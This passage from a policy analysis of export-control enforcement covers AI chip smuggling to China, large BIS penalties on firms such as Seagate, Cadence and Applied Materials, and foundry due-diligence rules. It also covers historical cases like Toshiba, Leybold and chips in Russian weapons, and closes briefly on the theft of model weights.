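The market has since changed in other ways. The US government licensed sales of the H200, then restricted rentals and exports to five countries. Newer chips replaced the B200 as the best available, and Huawei increased its production. Any of these changes could raise or lower black-market prices, and a higher price might mean only that Chinese companies wanted more chips.

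The routes in the cases have varied too. Hsu shipped through Singapore and Malaysia, the Super Micro servers went through Taiwan, and the order that Nvidia's staff questioned named a buyer in Thailand. Megaspeed's partners allegedly turned to Japan, a close American ally that attracts less suspicion. But that move followed a compliance hold, and the other routes overlapped in time, so the routes do not form a sequence in which each prosecution pushed smugglers somewhere new.

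Nobody has yet measured how much any of these prosecutions reduced smuggling. Researchers could start by recording each month what Chinese resellers charge for the same server, how long delivery takes and how much the server costs legally elsewhere. They could also test the effect of the Super Micro charges by comparing brands. If the charges disrupted supply, smuggled Super Micro servers should have become scarcer and more expensive after March 2026 relative to equivalent Dell servers with the same Nvidia chips. If both became more expensive, the cause could be rising demand or a general fear of prosecution. If neither did, other smugglers had probably replaced any lost supply.

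## Whether fines and legal duties change how firms behave

A broker in Shenzhen can ignore an American indictment more easily than a company with American offices, shareholders and export licences can. The structural approach relies on such companies to prevent diversion once diversion costs them enough. Since 2023 BIS has imposed several very large penalties on technology firms that sold to forbidden Chinese customers. These cases show roughly what the firms earned from the sales and paid in penalties, and give some evidence of whether other firms took notice.

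### Three large penalties

In August 2020 BIS extended its controls on Huawei to many foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Two of the world's three makers of hard disk drives, Western Digital and Toshiba, stopped selling them to Huawei. The third, Seagate, publicly announced that it would continue, so investigators did not have to uncover its plans. According to BIS (2023), Seagate sold Huawei 7.4 million drives for about $1.1 billion over the next 13 months, and extended more than $1 billion in credit to help it buy them. BIS fined Seagate $300 million.

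Staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary hid their sales of chip-design tools to the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List, by calling the customer "Central South CAD Center". BIS (2025) valued these sales at $45 million. The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes an email in which the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Cadence froze the account in September 2020 but did not report the sales to prosecutors, and it let the customer transfer its contracts to a related company. BIS subpoenaed Cadence's records a few months later.

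Applied Materials sold SMIC ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. It began building them in the United States and finished them in South Korea. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) explains that the company thought this made them Korean products, possibly outside American jurisdiction. BIS rejected the argument. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations. BIS did not say in its announcement how investigators learned of the shipments, though the company had told shareholders about grand jury subpoenas.

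BIS published an estimate of profit only for Seagate. Cadence's profit cannot have exceeded its sales, so its ratio in the table is a minimum. The figure for Applied Materials assumes that the machines earned the company's usual gross margin at the time, about 47 percent.

| Company | Illegal sales | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of sales | Penalty as a multiple of profit | Chance of punishment at which the sales stop paying |
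|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 | More than 2 | Just under 50% |
| Cadence | $45 million | $140 million | 3.1 | At least 3.1 | 32% or less |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252 million | 2 | About 4 | About 24% |

The last column is the profit divided by the penalty. If a company earns $59 million from illegal sales and would pay $252 million if caught, the expected penalty exceeds the profit once the chance of punishment is above 24 percent.

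The maximum civil fine is twice the value of a sale, so without criminal penalties, a firm can expect to lose money on an illegal sale only if its chance of being fined is more than half its profit margin. A server maker with a 10 percent margin should refuse the sale if the chance of a maximum fine is above 5 percent. A chip designer with a 70 percent margin, similar to Nvidia's, would profit on average until the chance reached 35 percent. Epoch AI guessed that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling. If every sale they found led to the maximum fine, that would easily deter the server maker but not the chip designer. Doubling the maximum, as Congress is considering, would lower the chip designer's threshold to 17.5 percent. A higher maximum may therefore matter more for rich, profitable sellers than for brokers, who often cannot pay the present one.

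Some transfers have no price, such as an engineer emailing a design file. For these, the Free Press Journal gives an alternative maximum fine of about $374,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large company. The equivalent maximum for military exports is $1.2 million.

### Costs beyond the fine

BIS let Seagate pay its $300 million fine in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years, according to AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei*. At 5 percent interest, the present value of those payments is about $264 million.

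Other parts of these settlements may worry executives more. BIS (2026) notes that the senior managers and compliance staff responsible for Applied Materials' shipments no longer work at the company. Seagate and Applied Materials also accepted suspended "denial orders", which would let BIS bar them from exporting if they broke the terms of their settlements. In 2018 BIS activated such an order against ZTE, and the company halted its main operations within a month. But the Trump administration soon lifted the order in return for a further $1 billion, so companies may doubt that the US government would let a large employer collapse, especially an American one.

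Larger fines do little when a company thinks its sales are legal. Before it settled, Seagate maintained that the Huawei rule did not cover its drives, and Applied Materials had a theory that assembly in Korea made its sales legal. Both arguments may have been self-serving, but a company that believes its own argument will not expect a fine. Clear rules would help more in such cases. Fines are meant more for cases like Cadence's, where the sales staff knew who the customer was and earned commissions on the sales.

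### Whether other firms took notice

The closest thing to an experiment is the case of the three hard drive makers, which faced the same rule and had the same customer, Huawei. Western Digital and Toshiba stopped selling to Huawei before BIS had fined anyone, so the legal duty was apparently enough for them. Seagate then took over their sales to Huawei, which shows that a company can lose business by complying when a competitor ignores the rule.

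It is harder to say whether the fine on Seagate deterred other firms. Cadence and Applied Materials had stopped their illegal sales before BIS announced the fine in April 2023, so it could not have influenced them. Bosch, the German engineering company, is a better test because it sold Huawei $72 million worth of controlled goods and software between 2020 and 2024, according to *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026). Its sales therefore did not stop immediately after Seagate received a record fine for supplying the same customer.

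Bosch, the foreign company mentioned earlier that reported itself and escaped prosecution, paid a $36 million penalty. This was half the value of its sales and a quarter of the $144 million maximum. A company in the same position would save money on average by reporting if it thought staying silent carried more than a 25 percent chance of paying the maximum. Below that, it would have a financial reason to report only if it feared prosecution. Cadence, which did not report itself, paid about six times as much as Bosch per dollar of sales. That difference may lead companies to report violations, but mainly those that expect BIS to find out anyway.

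### The chips that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei obtained far more computing power by deceiving a manufacturer than by buying hard drives. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, had been unable to supply Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found silicon made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered about $500 million of wafers as if for its own products. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

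Allen of CSIS estimates that these wafers contained more than two million dies, the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies and has about four-fifths of the computing power of an H100. Two million dies would therefore be enough for about 800,000 H100-equivalents, or 600,000 if a quarter of the dies failed during assembly. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the Nvidia chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000. One manufacturer's failure to identify a customer may thus have given China about as much computing power as all the smuggled Nvidia chips.

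This is strong support for making sellers check their customers, particularly since TSMC, as the manufacturer, had the chips' full layout but had relied on customers to tell it what their chips could do and who would use them. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and has since cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. In August 2026, almost two years after the discovery, the committee's letter still described a $1 billion penalty as "potential".

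### Presuming that a chip is restricted

In January 2025 BIS responded with the foundry due diligence rule (*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). Foundries manufacture chips for other companies to sell. The rule requires them, and the companies that package chips, to presume that any advanced processor they make is a restricted AI chip unless someone trustworthy confirms that it is not.

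ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes how to overcome this presumption. A designer that BIS has approved or authorised can vouch for the chip's performance. Alternatively, a foundry that packages the chip outside China, or an approved packaging company, can confirm that the chip has fewer transistors than the limit, which is usually about 30 billion. That is more than most phone processors have but far below the H100's 80 billion. Customers would find it much harder to lie about a chip's transistor count than about its intended use, because the manufacturer can check the count.

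The rule places the burden of proof on the seller and its customer, much as a deposit would for servers. It also affects harmless products. CSIS points out that BIS may refuse to let a foundry export an ordinary chip if nobody reliable will vouch for it. Chinese designers cannot get approval themselves, so they must use an approved packaging company.

Manufacturers seem to have changed their behavior. CSIS cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders to Chinese facilities for packaging, even where BIS had approved the packaging company. The House committee believes that TSMC and other foundries have followed the rule since it took effect. But the committee asked BIS whether it had found any chips that got past the rule, so the lack of another public scandal is weak evidence that none did. The possible $1 billion fine might have made TSMC more careful even without a new rule.

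For much of this period, it was unclear whether BIS could enforce the rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren explains in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the foundry rule did not itself require a licence. It made foundries treat more chips as restricted, but the worldwide licence requirement for restricted chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had said it would not enforce. A foundry could therefore have argued that it needed no licence to supply a front company in Malaysia if it did not know who was behind it. Alper reports that both Republicans and Democrats pressed the Commerce Department about this in the summer of 2026. Many manufacturers, which would have risked a great deal by guessing wrong, nevertheless kept to the stricter reading. This suggests that a duty can influence large firms even when its legal force is doubtful.

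To address the problem, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in November 2026 that required foundries to look for Chinese owners behind their customers. The rule also left designers in places that need a licence for AI chips with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes fears in South Korea that the change will hurt Samsung's foundry business and local packaging companies. BIS (2026) has given designers until December 31, 2026, to apply for its approval, more than eight months after the original deadline. Until then, much of the vetting depends on the foundries.

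### Red flags for sellers

BIS gave sellers of finished chips and servers advice instead of imposing a new presumption. Its May 2025 guidance listed warning signs of diversion, including data centres without confirmed power or cooling, and suggested checks such as finding out who owns a customer and when it was founded. The guidance did not require sellers to make these checks on every order, but under the knowledge standard BIS could count an ignored warning sign against them.

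The Malaysian front company that ordered 300 servers shows how much this might achieve. Each server needs about 10 kilowatts, so the company would have had to show that it had at least 3 megawatts of power, plus cooling. It might well have passed, because it had rented space in a real data centre. Questions about its age and previous business would have been harder for it to answer.

Cadence had many such warnings in its own files. Its finance staff noticed that the supposed design centre had no internet presence or credit history, and its technicians installed equipment on the university's campus. But the company employed only one export control officer. Carlson notes that Cadence was penalised even though it had asked the customer for a letter confirming that nothing improper was going on. BIS added together what different employees knew, so a large seller now has good reason to let its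 finance, technical and sales staff share their suspicions with someone who can stop an order.

There is little public evidence that the guidance changed sellers' habits. Super Micro had already put its hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed in June, a month after the guidance, but American authorities had already begun investigating that company. Nvidia introduced much stricter terms for cloud companies only in November 2026, during the scandal that *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) links to the Commerce Department's new rule. The timing suggests that companies react more to the prospect of a particular investigation than to general advice. Smaller resellers may not know about the advice, because the government has reduced its training and outreach while raising penalties, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration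 Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

### Pressure from shareholders

A company that breaks export controls may also face shareholder lawsuits, which Carlson and Huneke list among the costs of a violation, along with investigations and repairs to the compliance system. Rosen Law Firm, which represents investors, noted that Seagate's shares fell by $2.44, or 3.88 percent, the day after BIS announced the fine. Seagate had about 207 million shares, so its market value fell by about $500 million, more than the fine. Seagate also published its quarterly results that day, so the fine may explain only part of the fall.

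Shareholders who sue over a fall in the share price generally have to show that the company misled them, for example by describing its sales to Huawei as lawful when it knew they were not. Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for ignoring warnings or failing to set up any system of oversight, under a line of American cases that began with a 1996 ruling about the health company Caremark. Such claims are hard to win, but they give directors a personal reason to ask for regular reports on exports.

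Shareholder lawsuits usually follow a government investigation or a press report, so they make violations more expensive without making them much easier to find. Insurers and the company itself normally pay the settlements, rather than the executives who approved the sales. Diversion is most likely at private resellers, such as those in Malaysia, which have no public shareholders to sue them. The threat of a lawsuit could still encourage Nvidia, Dell or Super Micro to examine large buyers more closely.

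### The comparison with banks

Supporters of stricter duties often point to finance. Banks have to identify their customers, refuse criminal business and report suspicious activity. *It's Time for the Semiconductor Industry to Step Up*, a 2025 essay on Bruce Schneier's website, argues that banks take these duties seriously because failure leads to massive fines. Large banks' compliance teams often number in the thousands, according to the essay, compared with Cadence's single officer. The essay calls on chip firms to invest on a similar scale and give compliance managers a place among their top executives.

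The $6.4 billion in Securities and Exchange Commission penalties that the paper cites for 2022 is misleading, because it covered securities violations of all kinds and is weak evidence about money laundering. The paper's other example, TD Bank, partly undermines the argument, because a record fine on another bank had not made TD careful. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012 for failing to stop money laundering, but American prosecutors later found that TD had left 92 percent of its transaction volume outside its automatic monitoring between 2018 and 2024.

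Studies of anti-money-laundering duties have found that they cost a great deal and recover little criminal money. Europol estimated in 2016 that authorities in the European Union finally confiscated about 1.1 percent of criminal profits. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, calculated in 2020 that compliance costs worldwide were more than a hundred times the sums recovered. These figures don't count crimes that were deterred because the proceeds were too hard to launder, or cases that police solved with bank records. They still show that a large compliance industry can coexist with a large amount of laundering.

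Banks also have a reason to report too much. The economist Előd Takáts called this "crying wolf" in a 2011 paper. A bank can be fined for failing to report a criminal but usually faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer, so higher fines lead it to report almost everyone who looks unusual. Investigators then struggle to find the useful reports. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4 percent of its reports.

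The same could happen with chips. Suppose that sellers fill 5,000 large orders a year, 50 of them for front companies, and that BIS can investigate 500. If sellers report only the 500 most suspicious orders, and 40 of those are for front companies, BIS will find 40. If heavy fines make sellers report all 5,000, and BIS has to pick 500 at random, it will find about 5.

There is better evidence that a duty to identify customers can work. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up anonymous companies for them. Almost half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification. But firms in tax havens, which had come under heavy international pressure to check their clients, asked for it much more often than American firms, most of which had no legal duty to do so. This is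 directly relevant to chip smuggling because smugglers use the same kind of shell company.

Chips should also be easier to monitor than money. American financial firms file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, many about small sums. By contrast, a single AI server costs about $400,000, and a few large sites hold most of the chips. Each chip has a serial number, and an inspector can check whether it is still in its rack, whereas a banker reviewing an unusual payment often cannot tell whether the money came from a crime.

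Chip sellers have less control over their customers after a sale than banks, which can watch an account for years and freeze it. Cloud providers can also monitor and cut off the customers who rent their chips, so a duty to know customers may work best for them, while hardware sellers also need inspections or location checks. To keep firms from filing large numbers of reports just to protect themselves, BIS could require reports only for specific events, such as a chip that stops responding or a buyer that refuses an inspection.

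## What earlier export controls show

Western companies sold sensitive technology to rival states long before anyone smuggled AI chips. In the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian firm helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, and a German firm's equipment reached nuclear weapons programmes in Iraq and Pakistan. American microchips are still found in Russian missiles. The order of events gives some idea of why most of these companies later tightened their checks.

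### Submarine propellers and the Cold War embargo

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. CoCom could not punish anyone, and each member enforced the lists under its own law, so Soviet buyers could look for the country that checked least carefully. Japan was a promising choice. Its law treated exporting as a fundamental right, according to a chapter on Japanese controls from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science.

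In April 1981 a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB ordered four milling machines for $17.4 million from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. A case study from King's College London says the machines were two storeys high and could control nine axes of movement at once, so they could cut smoother and therefore quieter propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computerised controls. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company, says Toshiba Machine obtained a certificate that the sale needed no licence by describing the machines as having only two axes. The Christian Science Monitor reported that a source in Moscow tipped off the Japanese trade ministry, but the ministry took the company's denials at face value.

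The affair became public in 1987, and the chairman and president of Toshiba resigned. The criminal case achieved little. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* explains that the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had expired, so a Tokyo court could convict Toshiba Machine and two executives only for later supplying parts and software. The company was fined 2 million yen (about $16,000), less than a thousandth of what the four machines had cost.

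The American penalties were much more expensive. A 1988 trade law barred Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years and, with some exceptions, kept the whole Toshiba group out of American government contracts for the same period. Kongsberg and its trading subsidiary faced similar bans. President Reagan had thought that punishing two firms did not address the larger problem. In a September 1987 message, he blamed the allies' national control systems and called on their governments to repair them (Reagan Library, 1987).

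In July 1987 Japan promised to double its export control staff from 40 to 80, inspect manufacturers more closely and prosecute employees responsible for violations, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). It also raised the maximum prison term from three to five years and the maximum ban on exporting from one year to three. The trade ministry asked exporters to adopt internal compliance programmes, and Toshiba set up an office to review its own sensitive sales. All this came before the court convicted anyone in March 1988. The threat of losing American customers seems to have influenced both the government and the company more than the prosecution did. The reforms were limited, however, because the trade ministry, whose main job was to promote exports, kept its authority over the security agencies.

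Two panels of the National Academies assessed the embargo as a whole. In 1987 the first found that the Soviet Union's efforts to acquire Western technology were massive and often successful. Much of that success came from espionage, which export controls cannot stop. The panel also thought the United States controlled too many items to enforce the rules well, and estimated that US controls had cost the economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. It wanted a shorter list that all the allies would enforce. A second panel, in 1991, gave CoCom some credit for slowing Soviet military technology. With the Cold War ending, it recommended relaxing controls on sales to civilian buyers if inspectors could verify how the goods were used, and concentrating on the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Both panels worried more about how much to control and whether allies would cooperate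 than about the choice between investigators and company duties. A Pentagon panel under Fred Bucy had shared those concerns in 1976, and wanted to protect know-how more than finished products.

### Leybold's change of heart

Leybold, a German manufacturer of vacuum pumps and furnaces, supplied the nuclear programmes of Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa in the 1970s and 1980s. International inspectors linked two of its electron beam welders to Iraq's secret work on uranium enrichment (Albright and Gray 1993, *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic*). Leybold denied knowing what the welders were for. Iraq also wanted a foundry but did not buy it. In that case, an Iraqi negotiator's trip report suggests that Leybold's officials knew the foundry would make uranium metal for nuclear weapons (Albright 2002, *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System*).

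Leybold first faced bad publicity. Its officials said that press reports had cost it significant business in Japan and the United States. In October 1990 the company installed new managers and fired some of its staff, including one very senior official. Germany was tightening its export law around the same time. *Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium* (Rietz, 2002) dates the main changes to 1990 and 1992 and says they drastically increased the penalties. Companies also had to name a senior executive who would answer personally for illegal exports. At Leybold this was the chief executive, Horst Heidsieck. After the Gulf War of 1991, an American prosecutor opened a criminal investigation into a third welder, which Leybold's American subsidiary had exported to Iraq. Neither the American nor the German investigations led to a successful prosecution.

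In March 1992 Leybold published a charter that put preventing the spread of nuclear weapons above its commercial interests. The company promised to refuse even a legal sale if it had reason to believe the customer would use the product for nuclear weapons in certain countries. Staff had to answer 26 questions about a customer and its plans, such as whether the customer was offering unusually good terms or restricting Leybold's access to the rest of its plant. The shipping department could not release a product until the export control office signed the form. By 1993 that office had handled about 3,500 cases.

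Leybold did turn down legal business. It refused to supply an Israeli nuclear research centre with spare parts for about 100 pumps, and it would not start up a furnace it had already sold to India, even though it had to pay a substantial penalty. Albright reports that the policy cost Leybold tens of millions of Deutschmarks in sales. Its managers expected to earn more than that elsewhere, partly by repairing the company's reputation. Nvidia would have less reason to make the same choice, because China could be one of its largest markets.

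There is less evidence on how well the charter worked. Albright's account ends in 2002 and relies heavily on what Leybold's officials said, so it is better evidence that the company refused some orders than that it made no prohibited sales. Refusals also didn't always stop buyers from trying again. After Leybold rejected an Indian order, a trading company in Bangkok asked for the same equipment, and then a firm in Moscow did. Leybold caught both requests because it kept a database of refused orders. But it complained that German and American information about front companies was scattered and often classified, so even a determined seller needed help from the intelligence agencies.

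Other German suppliers remained open to abuse. From 1999 to 2004, a Munich trader bought pumps and other uranium enrichment equipment and shipped them to Pakistan, giving false information to get permission. A court sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison, Dawn reported. One manufacturer's strict rules could not stop him from buying from others, and prosecutors caught him only after five years of shipments.

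### Western chips in Russian weapons

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments restricted exports of the goods that Russian arms factories need most. They now prioritize 50 types of goods, including integrated circuits, bearings and machine tools. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that by January 2024 Ukrainian officials had identified about 2,800 foreign parts in Russian weapons, and that American companies had produced 72 percent of them. Most of the chips among these parts are much simpler and cheaper than an Nvidia GPU.

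Bilousova and colleagues, at the Kyiv School of Economics, used records of individual shipments to follow Russia's imports of the priority goods.

| Period | Average imports per month |
|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | $1.04 billion |
| March to July 2022 | $565 million |
| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion |
| January to October 2023 | $932 million |

The controls cut imports almost in half, but Russia found new routes in only about five months. In 2023 less than 5 percent of the goods came directly from the countries that had imposed the controls. Companies based in those countries still made at least 44 percent of the goods, most of which reached Russia through sellers in places such as China, Hong Kong and Turkey.

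More recent figures are more encouraging. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that the value of Russia's imports had been down by more than half for an extended period, and that China now supplied about 75 percent of them. But Russia no longer publishes detailed trade data, so these figures rely on what other countries report selling to it. The United Arab Emirates reports nothing at this level of detail, and other countries have reason to hide such sales, so the true fall is probably smaller. KSE Institute (2026) points out that the statistics also cannot separate goods made by Chinese companies from Western goods that passed through China.

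Russia pays more than other buyers for the goods it gets. In a later edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) calculated that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300 percent more than China's other customers did, or four times the price. Across all its suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50 percent for most of the war. Some of the price difference may not be due to the controls, because Russia was already paying China extra in 2021 and may buy more expensive models.

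A Bank of Finland study avoids part of this problem by looking at prices. Between 2021 and 2024, the price of controlled Chinese goods rose by 87 percent for Russia and 9 percent for other buyers, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). For example, Russia spent 76 percent more on Chinese ball bearings but received 13 percent fewer, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, so the average price roughly doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2). Trade figures in dollars can therefore hide a real shortage. The markups of 30 to 50 percent on smuggled AI chips are similar to Russia's overall premium but far below the premium it pays on Chinese goods, which suggests that smuggling to China could still be made more expensive.

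The most sudden change came from pressure on banks. In 2023 India usually sold Russia $1 million to $10 million a month of goods such as electronic components and navigation equipment. In August 2024 it sold $137 million. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that it might punish those that handled payments for such goods, and by September sales had fallen to $7 million. India and Russia were also trying to rebalance their trade, so the warning may not explain the whole drop. But the warning didn't require investigators to find individual exporters. Banks in Malaysia or Singapore that depend on access to dollars might respond the same way to a warning about payments for AI servers.

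Restricting intermediaries can also enrich those that remain. Coopman, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) use a theoretical model to show that isolating the countries that help evade sanctions may give them more chances to profit (*The Geometry of Inconvenience and Perverse Equilibria in Trade Networks*). Higher prices for sanctioned goods are partly the aim of a government that mainly wants Russia to have fewer weapons.

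### What the Senate found at four chipmakers

In September 2023 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations began to examine AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, whose chips were among those investigators most often found in Russian weapons. Its report, *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), describes clear warning signs in the companies' own sales figures. Their combined exports to Kazakhstan were over 550 times greater in 2023 than in 2021, and those to Armenia nearly 12 times greater.

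Manufacturers also received direct warnings when Conflict Armament Research, a group that examines captured weapons, asked them to look up who had bought a particular chip. The answers can reveal which distributor or front company diverted it.

| Company | Response to tracing requests | Changes to its checks |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Useful answers after three to four months | Added export control questions to distributor audits from late 2023 |
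| Analog Devices | Had not engaged with 20 requests by March 2024 | Reviewed its whole programme after the invasion and stopped selling to brokers |
| Intel | Answers after one to 14 months, some of little use | New policies under review in 2024 |
| Texas Instruments | Had sent no findings by July 2024, despite over 100 requests | Began searching its records around the time of a Senate hearing in February 2024 |

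Analog Devices did poorly on tracing but was the quickest to change its sales practices. Its new team blocked $66 million of sales in fiscal 2023. None of the four companies audited the export controls of all its distributors every year, although an AMD official told the subcommittee that such audits were "not difficult".

In early 2024 BIS gave each of the four companies customs data to compare with its own sales records. All of them found customers who might be supplying Russia and took steps to stop selling to them. AMD then used commercial software to find 11 more. The companies could have done this sooner. When the Kyiv School of Economics published an analysis of similar data in June 2023, several banks called to ask how they could use it, but no chipmaker did. Banks face fines for failing to look for suspicious customers, whereas a chipmaker could still plausibly say it did not know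 where its chips were going. This comparison makes banks' duties look more effective than the record on money laundering does, at least at getting companies to pay attention.

Texas Instruments said that any shipments of its chips to Russia were "illicit and unauthorized" and that it investigated evidence of diversion, according to Fortune (2024). The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2024) proposes that BIS vet distributors and that chipmakers be presumed innocent if they sell through vetted ones. This would bring careful distributors more business, but it would also give manufacturers less reason to watch for signs of diversion, such as a 550-fold jump in sales to Kazakhstan.

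In a second report, in December 2024, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also criticized BIS for weak enforcement. Russia's imports of priority goods involved more than 800,000 transactions in ten months of 2023, too many for any plausible number of agents to check, and they averaged about $11,000 each.

### What controls cost the firms that obey

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines what happens to American companies when BIS restricts one of their Chinese customers. The study matched BIS's lists with a database of suppliers and customers. It then compared affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

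The affected suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more of their relationships with Chinese customers, even excluding the listed ones. They also formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships in China. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared further controls or that unlisted Chinese customers would pass goods to a listed company. If so, the threat of liability made firms avoid risky buyers without anyone prosecuting the firms.

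However, the database draws on company filings, press releases and news reports, so it would not show a chip that reached the same Chinese customer through two resellers and a front company. The study is good evidence that firms stop dealing openly with customers the government has named, but much weaker evidence that they find hidden customers.

Obeying the controls was expensive for the affected suppliers. In the weeks around the announcement, their shares fell by about 2.5 percent more than expected from the market's movements. The 156 suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or about $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits and employment also declined, and they did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. The $130 billion is investors' estimate of all future losses, so it is not comparable with the National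 Academies' calculation of the yearly cost for 1985. Some of it may also reflect fear of further controls.

The average loss is nearly three times Seagate's $300 million fine for supplying Huawei, so a company that thought only about money might be tempted to keep selling and risk the penalty. Most suppliers apparently did not, which suggests that they also feared prosecution, a ban on exporting or damage to their reputation. Investors add to the pressure, but they punish careful exporters as much as careless ones. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that mutual fund managers responded to new controls by selling shares in companies that export to China.

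The controls also helped some competitors. Listed Chinese firms found new suppliers at home, and revenues rose at their existing suppliers outside the United States. CoCom's critics saw the same weakness in controls that only one country enforces.

### How often firms changed without a prosecution

Two of the six companies whose reforms these cases describe made changes while prosecutors were pursuing a subsidiary. Toshiba did so before the court convicted anyone, and Leybold published its charter after the American investigation had begun. But Leybold had replaced its managers before that investigation, in response to bad publicity and lost sales, and German law was becoming stricter at the same time. No prosecution preceded the changes at the four American chipmakers. Analog Devices began its review after the invasion, and the others acted mostly once the Senate or BIS was asking questions.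 These cases suggest that companies usually need outside pressure to reform, but that the pressure doesn't have to include a conviction.

Six companies are a small and unrepresentative sample. Albright wrote about Leybold because it had reformed, and there are fewer case studies of companies that quietly continued as before. The changes also came late. Toshiba Machine had delivered its machines years before the scandal, and chips had been reaching Russia through new routes for over a year when the Senate inquiry began.

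The New York Fed's results suggest that many companies stop selling to a named customer as soon as the government forbids it. But looking for customers who hide their identity costs money and may reveal unwelcome facts, and companies have seldom done it until someone made their ignorance embarrassing or expensive. Prosecution can do that, but Congress, journalists and foreign customers have done it too.

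### Milling machines, microchips and AI servers

AI servers resemble Toshiba's milling machines in some ways and the cheap chips in Russian missiles in others.

| | Milling machines for the Soviet navy | Ordinary chips and parts for Russia | AI servers for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical value | Over $4 million each | About $11,000 per shipment | About $400,000 each |
| Quantity that matters | Four machines | Hundreds of thousands of shipments | Hundreds or thousands of servers to train a leading model |
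| Need for the seller after delivery | High | Low | Moderate |
| Other sources | A few Western makers | Many, including Chinese makers | Chinese chips, but slower and scarcer |

Unlike an ordinary microchip, a server is valuable enough to be worth inspecting. A Chinese developer also needs many servers, so a control that stops most of them can still do a lot of good. CoCom had much less room for error, because four milling machines were enough to help the Soviet navy.

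Machine makers had more influence over their customers after a sale than Nvidia has. Toshiba Machine was still sending the Soviet Union parts and software in 1984, and India's furnace was of little use until someone started it up. A smuggled server can run without Nvidia's help, although repairs may be difficult. Nvidia can gain some of Leybold's influence, but only if its chips regularly require something from the company, such as renewed permission to run.

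## Models: stolen weights and copied outputs

An AI model can leak without anything going missing, because a thief can copy its weights or a rival can train another model on its outputs. An inspector can notice that a smuggled server has left its rack, but has no such sign that a model has been copied. The company that owns the model therefore has to do most of the work to prevent leaks.

### Why an arrest cannot recover a model

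The weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. A thief with a steady one-gigabit-a-second connection could copy four terabytes in about nine hours. The thief would get the model's abilities without the research team, months of work and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into building it, and could modify it freely.

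Police who catch a chip smuggler in time can seize the servers. They can also delete any copies of stolen weights they find, but a single copy in China would make the loss permanent. Prosecution can therefore only discourage the next thief. The harm is limited, because whoever receives the weights still needs chips to run the model, and better models soon replace it. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) cites a British government assessment that leading Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trail American ones by about eight months. A successful theft might save a Chinese developer roughly that much time.

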